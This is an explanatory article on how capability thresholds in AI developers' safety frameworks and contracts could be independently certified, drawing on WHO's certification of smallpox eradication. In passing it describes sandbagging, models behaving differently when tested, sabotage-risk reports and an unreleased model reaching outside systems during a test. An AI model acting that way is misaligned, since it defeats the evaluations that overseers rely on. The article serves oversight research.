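# How capability thresholds in AI safety policies and contracts could be independently certified

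## What a capability threshold is and what certifying one means

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a policy, law or contract requires something to happen. The best-known thresholds are in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers of the most advanced models set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards each one requires. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls such a rule an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer must delay the model if necessary until they are. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when a capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can accept the same rule, because it requires safeguards once the capability appears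 and little beyond testing until then.

Someone has to judge whether the "if" condition has been met, and usually the developer does. Certification is a formal finding that a model does or does not meet a stated criterion, made by a person or body other than the party whose claim is at issue.

Help with making a biological weapon is the usual example of a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for this capability. A model reaches the "High" level when it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could manage with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have security controls against theft of the model, and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. A model reaches the "Critical" level when it enables an expert to develop a highly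 dangerous new agent, or when it can run the whole engineering process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets similar thresholds with different consequences. A model reaches the upper threshold if it can stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic plans to respond by extending its existing protections to more kinds of use and sending policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early, but it is not obliged to halt.

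Contracts can contain thresholds too. Under an agreement that OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, loosely an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI would declare that AGI had arrived, and a panel of independent experts would verify the declaration. Windows Central noted that OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel had verified it. The AGI clause lasted only until April 2026, according to a history by the software developer Simon Willison, but it remains the clearest case of large sums depending on an outside judgment of what an AI can do.

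### Four acts that people run together

Saying that a model "has reached" a threshold combines four acts. Someone writes the threshold, someone tests the model, someone determines from the evidence whether the model meets the criterion, and someone decides how to respond.

The case of Astra, an OpenAI model, shows the four in sequence. The 2025 framework had defined a Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In early August 2026, OpenAI ran internal evaluations on the unreleased model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. After more testing, OpenAI announced in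 *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

OpenAI performed all four acts itself, and it returned to the first before it had finished the third. In mid-August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after Astra came near the threshold. Astra was not involved in the breach. A first real case is a good reason to revise a rule, but when the same people write the rule and run the tests, an outsider will struggle to tell whether the new rule is better or more convenient.

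A certifier needs to take over only the finding of whether a model has crossed the threshold. Experts in measurement have no special standing to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, or what a society should give up to prevent it. The developer can still do some of the testing, as long as the certifier can check it. It also helps to leave the decision about what happens next to a government or a board, because a panel will feel more pressure to shade its verdict if that verdict automatically stops a product worth billions.

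### Why "not crossed" is harder to prove than "crossed"

A certifier may have to find either that a model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, and the two findings require different kinds of evidence. A good demonstration can establish that a model has crossed one. If a model breaks into a series of well-defended systems while competent witnesses watch, it has that capability, and later failures don't change that. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold is a claim about everything the model could do with any prompt, tools or further training, and testers try only a small part of that range.

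When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model that seems harmless in testing might perform quite differently with another prompt, more tools or some extra training. Serious testing therefore includes elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A model may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on a test. OpenAI treats sandbagging as a research problem, and its framework proposes either a way of testing that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

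Testers often get around the difficulty by setting an easier task. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about biology is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through building a weapon, so a poor score is evidence that it has not crossed the threshold. Once a model passes the easier test, its score no longer supports that conclusion. The score doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold either, since the model may only be good at exams or have memorised similar questions. Anthropic (2026) described a broadly similar problem in February with a threshold for automating AI research. It found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

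OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is a similar verdict between yes and no, and any certifier will need one like it. One way to handle the uncertainty is to add a buffer, requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near. Being unsure then matters less, though somebody still has to judge what counts as near.

The contrast between certifying "crossed" and "not crossed" is somewhat weaker for weapons, because nobody can run the decisive experiment. In the ideal version, as the Carnegie primer describes it, researchers would give novices the model and basic equipment, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or ask the model questions, so in biology even a finding of "crossed" will rest on indirect evidence. A finding of "not crossed"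 needs the same indirect evidence, plus a reason to believe that the model has no stronger capabilities that the testers were unable to elicit.

### Who gains from which answer

Under a safety framework, finding that a model has crossed a threshold costs the developer money and delays its work. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced around Astra has a computing overhead of about 20%. A developer therefore has a reason to delay finding that a threshold was crossed, or never to do so if it can leave the question open indefinitely. This incentive matters even if no one cheats, as long as staff check alarming results for errors and accept reassuring ones. Developers also have reasons to report a crossing. A company that misses a real danger will be blamed for it, and announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. OpenAI itself published the finding about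 Astra.

The AGI clause reversed the developer's interest. OpenAI had "an obvious incentive" to announce AGI early and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had an incentive to make that harder, according to a news article, *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. Microsoft would presumably have profited most if AGI were never declared. OpenAI could therefore have wanted a panel judging whether a model was AGI to be easy to convince, and a panel judging whether the same model had crossed a safety threshold to be hard to convince.

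Outsiders also have incentives to declare a threshold crossed too early or too late. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to declare it late, while a campaigning group that relies on warnings for support has a reason to do so early. A rival developer would also like to see a competitor's model declared over the threshold. Governments could lean either way, depending on whether they are more afraid of falling behind other countries or of being blamed for a disaster. Only the people who would use the model, or be harmed by its misuse, have much interest in a finding that comes at the right time, and they take no part in the decision.

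Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate, although for now its chief executive and one other officer make the final decision. The chief executive has since called for legislation that includes testing, auditing and outside evaluators embedded in the companies (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

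### How outsiders certified the end of smallpox

Public health faced a similar problem decades earlier. The last person to catch smallpox naturally developed the rash in Somalia on 26 October 1977. On 9 December 1979 the Global Commission for the Certification of Smallpox Eradication, a panel of scientists and health officials from many countries, concluded that the disease was gone worldwide. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), unanimously accepted that conclusion on 8 May 1980. Specialists use "elimination" for the end of a disease's continuous transmission in one country or region, and reserve "eradication" for its permanent end worldwide.

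WHO wanted outsiders to make the finding because governments would drop their precautions against smallpox only if they trusted it. Every country was paying for routine vaccination, travellers had to carry vaccination certificates, and many experts had always doubted that smallpox could be eradicated. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in WHO's history of the campaign, acknowledges that national health authorities and WHO's own staff had a stake in the answer. Local officials also had reasons not to report cases. In Indonesia, they had suppressed reports of known cases for fear of punishment. In parts of India, a health officer who reported a case risked a transfer because superiors took it as proof of careless vaccination. WHO and several governments responded by offering rewards for reports. WHO's own reward, offered in 1978 for a confirmed case passed from person to person,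 reached $1,000, but nobody collected it.

National health authorities, often with WHO's help, wrote a country report on how they had ended smallpox transmission and how they had searched for cases since. When WHO judged the country ready, an international commission of independent experts visited, usually for no more than three or four weeks. The experts could examine only a very small fraction of the population, so they read the records, chose which villages and clinics to inspect, and assessed whether the country's surveillance would have caught smallpox if it had been spreading during the previous two years. They then either declared themselves satisfied or listed what else they required. Between 1973 and 1979 such commissions certified 63 countries. The Global Commission, set up in 1978, dealt with 16 more by other means, accepted signed declarations from the rest, and reported to WHO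 for the Assembly's decision.

The four acts fell largely to different people here. WHO's expert committees wrote the criterion, national staff did most of the searching, the commissions made the finding, and the Assembly and its member governments decided what followed. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) records that routine vaccination ended, but that as a precaution the policy also provided for investigating suspected cases, holding a reserve of vaccine and supervising the remaining laboratory virus stocks.

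### How far the comparison holds

Smallpox is a useful precedent for AI because "there is no smallpox here" and "this model cannot help a novice build a weapon" are both claims of absence. In both cases, the people best placed to make the claim have a stake in its truth, and burdensome precautions depend on the answer. The commissions' central question applies to AI almost unchanged, namely whether the tests would have shown the ability if the model had it. The AGI clause fits less well because the interested party was claiming that AGI had arrived. Its nearest counterpart in public health is a ruling that a disease has come back.

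The comparison with smallpox is weakest when it comes to what a certifier has to find. Smallpox virus is one fixed thing, and a person either has the disease or does not. The disease was also unusually easy to certify. It had no animal reservoir, and infections without visible illness were rare and did not spread it, so searchers could find the virus by looking for sick people. *The Certification of Eradication* notes that the same criterion would be impossible for plague or tuberculosis. A capability, by contrast, is a matter of degree. The developers' thresholds rely heavily on words like "meaningful" and "significantly", and the same model may fall short of a threshold with one user and one set of tools and far exceed it with another. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test, which the virus could not do.

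A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold also gets weaker with age, as users discover better prompts and connect the model to better tools, and it does not cover the developer's next model. By contrast, every month without a case made the end of smallpox more certain, because a hidden chain of infection would have needed hundreds of new victims to keep going, and somebody would have noticed them.

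## Who decides today under the developers' own safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three leading developers to adopt frontier safety frameworks, and each still judges for itself whether its models have reached a capability threshold. Staff gather the evidence, and executives or an internal committee decide. Outsiders can sometimes see much of that evidence and publish their disagreement, but none of the three frameworks lets them change the decision.

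### The rules at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, relies on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Internal specialists draft each report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the models. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. The board and the trust need to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from rivals' models.

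Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only when the report both covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research and has a public version that omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The company therefore has to find that a model crossed the threshold before it must let an outsider check its reasoning, which is backwards if the worry is that the company will miss a crossing.

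The trust can ask for a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers receive an almost complete report, have 30 days to comment, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its findings were right.

At OpenAI, staff report their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders. The group considers whether a model has reached a threshold and recommends safeguards, but, as The Decoder noted, it does not make the final decision. Under version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate does, and the board can reverse that decision.

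The same version lets OpenAI take its competitors into account. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This provision affects only how OpenAI responds to a finding about a model's risk, so a certifier could still make the finding, though it would matter less.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document that explains how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but was rewriting it three months later.

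Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. The company runs early-warning tests that should raise an alarm before a model reaches one of these levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a broader assessment that builds on those tests and includes an explicit judgement of whether the risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before any broad release.

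Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the April update as an improvement overall, but called its new governance section "thin" and said the framework still relied on internal judgment.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025); rewrite under way in August 2026 | 3.1 (April 2026) |
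| Who prepares the evidence | Internal specialists, who draft a risk report | Staff, who report to the Safety Advisory Group | Internal teams, through early-warning tests and a wider assessment |
| Who makes the finding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice | The company; an internal body approves the safety case |
| Who can overrule it | Board and trust, but only where the case rests on rivals' risks | The board | No outside body |
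| What part outsiders have | Compulsory review in one situation; otherwise by invitation or at the trust's request | By invitation | "Where required or appropriate" |
| What the company publishes | Risk reports with redactions; a system card for each major model | System cards | The framework and model cards |

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which also judge their own models.

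### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that as a general promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

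Anthropic must still delay in narrower circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic must match them.

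The treatment of doubt also changed, which may matter more to a certifier than the pause. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if it could show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it had to apply the stricter safeguards. The current threshold for automating AI research counts as crossed only "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, so a model is treated as below the threshold when Anthropic is unsure.

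The new policy did give outsiders a larger role. The February revision introduced the risk reports and the plan to have independent reviewers comment on them. In April the trust gained the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

### Findings on named models

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports a long series of tests, including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, virology problems, and attempts to evade DNA suppliers' screening. Anthropic concluded from these tests that it could not rule out the level of uplift (how much better people do with the model than without it) described in its threshold. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was similarly tentative about whether a novice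 could use the model to synthesise something like COVID, saying in a press interview that Longterm Wiki reproduces that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

An outsider could have checked this finding fairly well from the published card. "Cannot rule out" is a claim about the evidence, and a reader who knows which tests the company ran and how the model scored can judge whether the results leave room for doubt. Outsiders could not have repeated the trials, because a full description would be hazardous. They had little need to, since an error by Anthropic would have meant only that the model had more protection than it required.

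Anthropic handled doubt differently in February 2026, while version 2.2 of its policy was still in force. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. As the previous section described, it conceded that a crossing was getting hard to rule out. But it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had promised such reports with its previous model, to avoid relying solely on subjective assessments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and unlikely to give reliable answers for the next generation.

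By the summer of 2026, whether its models met the lower weapons threshold was almost a settled question at Anthropic. That threshold concerns whether a model can help people with basic training make known weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said it would "treat the model as having" that capability. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way.

When a developer treats a model as past a threshold, it decides on safeguards without fully establishing what the model can do. An outsider can check that the safeguards exist and try to get round them, but can't test a finding about the model's capabilities, because the developer hasn't made one. This is a reasonable way to save effort when the safeguards have few drawbacks, but they do burden some users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying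 model. Everyone can use it as Fable, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but biomedical researchers who want the less restricted Mythos have to apply for it.

The higher threshold, for help in developing novel weapons, is a harder case because Anthropic has repeatedly found that its models fall short of it but has grown less sure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In May 2025 it had responded to roughly this kind of doubt by applying the stricter safeguards, but this time it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

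In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on difficult scientific problems and expert graders scored their reports. One of the problems concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- No report so far had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
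- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4.
- Of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem, 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.
- The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited research that was only superficially relevant, for example, and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

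Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, because it was only modestly better than the last one. But he asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The first complaint limits what any outsider could have verified. A reader can see that the time saved nearly doubled between two models while the feasibility scores stayed low. But without a cut-off fixed in advance, neither a reader nor a certifier can tell whether 15 days is reassuring or alarming. The verdict rests on Anthropic's view that poor judgment still holds the model back. This expert opinion may well be right, but other experts would need to see the reports themselves to test it.

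Outsiders were less involved in assessing biological risks than other risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although METR had assessed the model's ability to do AI research.

OpenAI's rating of Astra is the case outsiders could check best, once they had access. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. It later confirmed the rating for that model, now named GPT-6 Astra, and has since given GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

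Unlike Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI used "cannot rule out" as a provisional finding, taking precautions at once and making a firmer finding 25 days later. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that around that time the company had tightened controls across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. These steps were partly a response to a separate incident, in which an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test.

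Someone with only OpenAI's announcements could do little more than compare the reported feats with the framework's definition. A tester with access to the model could try it on real defences, as the UK AI Security Institute did. It reported in December that both Astra models had broken into its hardest simulated network. OpenAI's finding was also positive, so a successful demonstration could support it directly. None of Anthropic's findings on weapons could be confirmed that way.

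### The dispute over automated AI research

The clearest disagreement about whether a developer has applied its own framework correctly concerns Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.4 gives two ways of crossing it. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or there has been a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second way has several parts:

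1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the normal rate. It has to be double both the rate the company would have expected and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, measured over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

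In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

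METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at the months that followed. Most of the METR staff on the study judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Readers cannot follow the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say that redactions had affected them. It also reported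 that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and argued from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted text. She cites two of the study's findings: that capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation was probably most of the reason the pace had lasted. These findings fit the first two parts of the definition fairly well, but they are weaker evidence for the third, because a rate that has doubled may then hold steady rather than keep rising.

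Anthropic had addressed that case on 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. It said it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It wrote that the threshold was meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. This reason is coherent, and the company recorded the change openly. The change was also the second revision of this threshold in just over three months, and it came a week before the date to which METR's judgment applies, when Anthropic's own central estimate was just short of the threshold.

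Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any leading developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if, as worded, the threshold hasn't been met. On that view, a framework shows what the developer is worried about but binds it only loosely.

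Anthropic's stated position has since moved closer to that of its critics. In early November, it told prospective investors in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, it judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz rejected that finding but accepted the one on weapons.

Both sides put the acceleration close to two, and METR shared Anthropic's view of the risk in July. They disagree only about which side of the threshold a figure like 1.97 falls on, when it could easily be off by more than its distance from the threshold, and whether the company that set the threshold should decide. A crossing would make outside review compulsory for heavily redacted reports and could trigger the conditional duties to delay. Anthropic had let METR see the private report without being obliged to.

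### Should developers keep the decision?

Developers know most about their own models, and the dispute with METR shows why that matters. The most informative evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic was inside the company, and outsiders without access would have had only the public wording. Outside evaluators depend heavily on what the company tells them even before an ordinary release. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR ran few tests of its own and had ten business days of access in which to run them. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

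This is a good argument for having developers prepare the evidence, but a weaker one for having them make the finding. Once METR could see the private material, it reached its own judgment, which differed from the company's on the point that mattered.

Developers also have reasons to limit what they publish. A full account of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and a full account of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor, as Anthropic said of its redactions. An outsider could still read the evidence in confidence and publish a verdict, although the public would then have to take the outsider's reasoning on trust as well. Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, take this approach further.

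The developers' argument about speed is the hardest to answer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks apart, while METR's study of research at the company took several months. A certifier that needed that long for each model would always rule after the next one was out. And a company that suspects a serious danger should not have to wait for a panel before it acts. OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests a way to separate precautions from formal findings. It took precautions while it was still in doubt and made the formal finding 25 days later, slightly less than the 30 days Anthropic gives its outside reviewers. But even a month of doubt can be a long time when a company is already using the model internally.

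The problem with a developer assessing its own models is that outsiders cannot reliably tell when it gets something wrong, even if most of its findings are right. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's assessments as "a function of vibes", but he also thinks that they usually lead to good decisions. The company chooses the tests, decides how high a score would be worrying, can revise the threshold, and selects what to publish. At Anthropic, the two executives who judge whether a risk assessment is adequate also decide whether to go ahead with the model.

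Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which was probably true of the models of 2024. But the public learned about the missing techniques only because Anthropic looked for them and chose to disclose them.

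## Writing a threshold that an outsider can test

More data would have helped only a little in the dispute between Anthropic and METR, because the wording of the threshold did not settle what to do with a figure so close to two. If whoever wrote a threshold used the word "significant", the certifier has to decide how much is significant, which is a policy decision that looks like a measurement. WHO's experts faced the same problem with smallpox and had dealt with most of it before the first certification commission met in 1973.

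### How WHO defined the end of smallpox

Under WHO's first definition of smallpox eradication, from 1962, a country that had recently had persistent smallpox could consider it eradicated if no cases occurred in the three years after "the end of a satisfactory vaccination programme". An inspector would have struggled to apply this definition because it set no standard for a satisfactory programme and did not require anyone to look for cases during the three years.

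A WHO scientific group wrote a new definition of smallpox eradication in 1967, and an expert committee restated it in slightly different words in 1971. Eradication now meant "the elimination of clinical illness caused by variola virus". Inspectors had to find out whether people were still falling ill with smallpox and whether the country's surveillance was good enough to detect cases, but no one had to grade the vaccination campaign any more.

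The new definition worked because smallpox had no animal reservoir, caused few silent infections, passed directly from one person to another and did not lie dormant in the body. These features made its eradication unusually easy to certify, since the absence of visible illness could stand in for the absence of naturally spreading virus. The Rockefeller Foundation's health commission nominated yellow fever for global eradication in 1915, but the goal stopped making sense in the mid-1930s, when scientists realised that animals also carried the virus.

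Some experts wanted the definition of smallpox eradication to include the destruction of all virus stocks. WHO left this out because nobody could have checked it. *The Certification of Eradication* explains that inspectors would have had to search the freezers of every laboratory in the world. The definition also excluded "well-defined and contained importations", so that a traveller who brought the disease into a country would not undo that country's success.

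Both exclusions mattered in August and September 1978, when the world's last smallpox cases occurred in Birmingham, England. They involved virus that the university's virology laboratory was using for experiments. The United Kingdom had been free of endemic smallpox since 1934, and the Global Commission treated the outbreak like an importation, as a contained event in a country where the disease no longer circulated. This was sensible, but it required interpretation, because the committee had written about importations and not about laboratories. The outbreak also showed a drawback of making the definition testable, since the danger came from the virus stocks that WHO had left out.

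The committee also had to define the area a verdict covered. Because smallpox crossed borders so easily, the committee allowed the word "eradication" only for a whole continent. In practice, this rule was followed only in the Americas. Waiting for all of Africa and Asia would have taken too long, so commissions certified countries there in stages and used the terms "elimination" or "interruption of transmission" instead. An international consultation endorsed the 1971 definition without change in 1977, and the Global Commission did the same in 1978 and 1979, so everyone knew years in advance what they would have to show.

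### Four AI thresholds against a checklist

To test a threshold, an outsider needs to know what to observe, under what conditions, with what tools and effort, compared with what baseline, and by what date. The definition of smallpox eradication covered nearly all of this. Inspectors looked for clinical illness in places with active surveillance at least two years after the last known case. They needed no baseline because the target was zero.

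The table applies the same questions to three thresholds from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and to OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

| | Known weapons (Anthropic) | Novel weapons (Anthropic) | Automated AI research (Anthropic) | Critical cybersecurity (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key wording | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | "double the rate of progress" | "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" |
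| What is observed | Help with making and using a weapon | A team managing without a specialist it would otherwise recruit | The pace of AI progress, or the replacement of all research staff | Working attacks on previously unknown flaws, or complete new attack strategies |
| Conditions | Users with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | A team with recent PhDs from top programmes | Research at Anthropic | Well-defended real systems, no human help |
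| Tools and effort | Not stated | Millions of dollars; no time limit | Up to about five times the cost of staff, for replacement only | Not stated |
| Baseline | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Progress without much AI help | None needed |
| Date | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's threshold comes closest to the smallpox definition. An attack on a computer system either works or fails, and a witness can watch it happen. But OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many" or what makes one "hardened", and it sets no limit on time or money. A model that breaks into three systems in a day might deserve a different verdict from one that needs a month of expensive computing to do the same.

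Even a fairly clear threshold can change when its author paraphrases it. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra had met this one, it explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". That is slightly less demanding than working with no human intervention. The explanation also left out the original requirement that the flaws be "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not present it as an amendment, and Astra may well meet both versions. But a certifier would need to know which version to apply to a model that needed occasional human intervention.

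Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most carefully specified of the four, largely because its footnotes describe the team and set the scale of harm at COVID-19 or worse. But it would be less useful to a certifier than OpenAI's, because nobody can stage the event it describes. Researchers could test Anthropic's threshold for known weapons by running a trial with a harmless substitute, but Anthropic doesn't say how much help is significant or what to compare it with.

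OpenAI measures a model's help with known biological weapons against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measures help with novel ones against the models of 2023. Both baselines stay fixed as models improve. If developers instead compared each model only with the one before it, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any model crossing the threshold. But a fixed baseline gets harder to recreate over time, since a trial in 2026 has to find participants who will work for weeks without the tools they now use every day.

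The threshold for automated AI research involves the most arithmetic and is perhaps the hardest to apply. Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years in one would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Anthropic warns that this is different from making researchers twice as productive, because doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the output. It does not specify which measure of "aggregate capabilities" should show the doubling, so two certifiers could choose different measures and disagree.

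It is also unclear whether the verdict applies to a single model or to the direction of the company's research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes "or expects" the faster progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the policy requires outside review of certain reports covering a *model* that crosses the threshold, and the finding given to investors did not rest on any existing model. WHO's committee avoided this problem by stating whether its terms applied to a country or a continent.

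Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, and a precise rule based on a wrong guess could be worse than a vague one. But changing definitions make a certifier's job harder. Besides the changes to the AI research threshold, the contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list an update to the novel weapons threshold. Certifiers could still check developers that keep revising their thresholds if each certification named the version it applied and no change took effect while a verdict was pending.

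### Capability, risk, computing power or test scores

A threshold does not have to refer to a capability. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to respond to 98 statements about thresholds in autumn 2024 and ran a public consultation alongside. Respondents discussed several kinds of threshold and found serious faults in each. In general, the closer a threshold is to the harm people worry about, the harder it is to measure.

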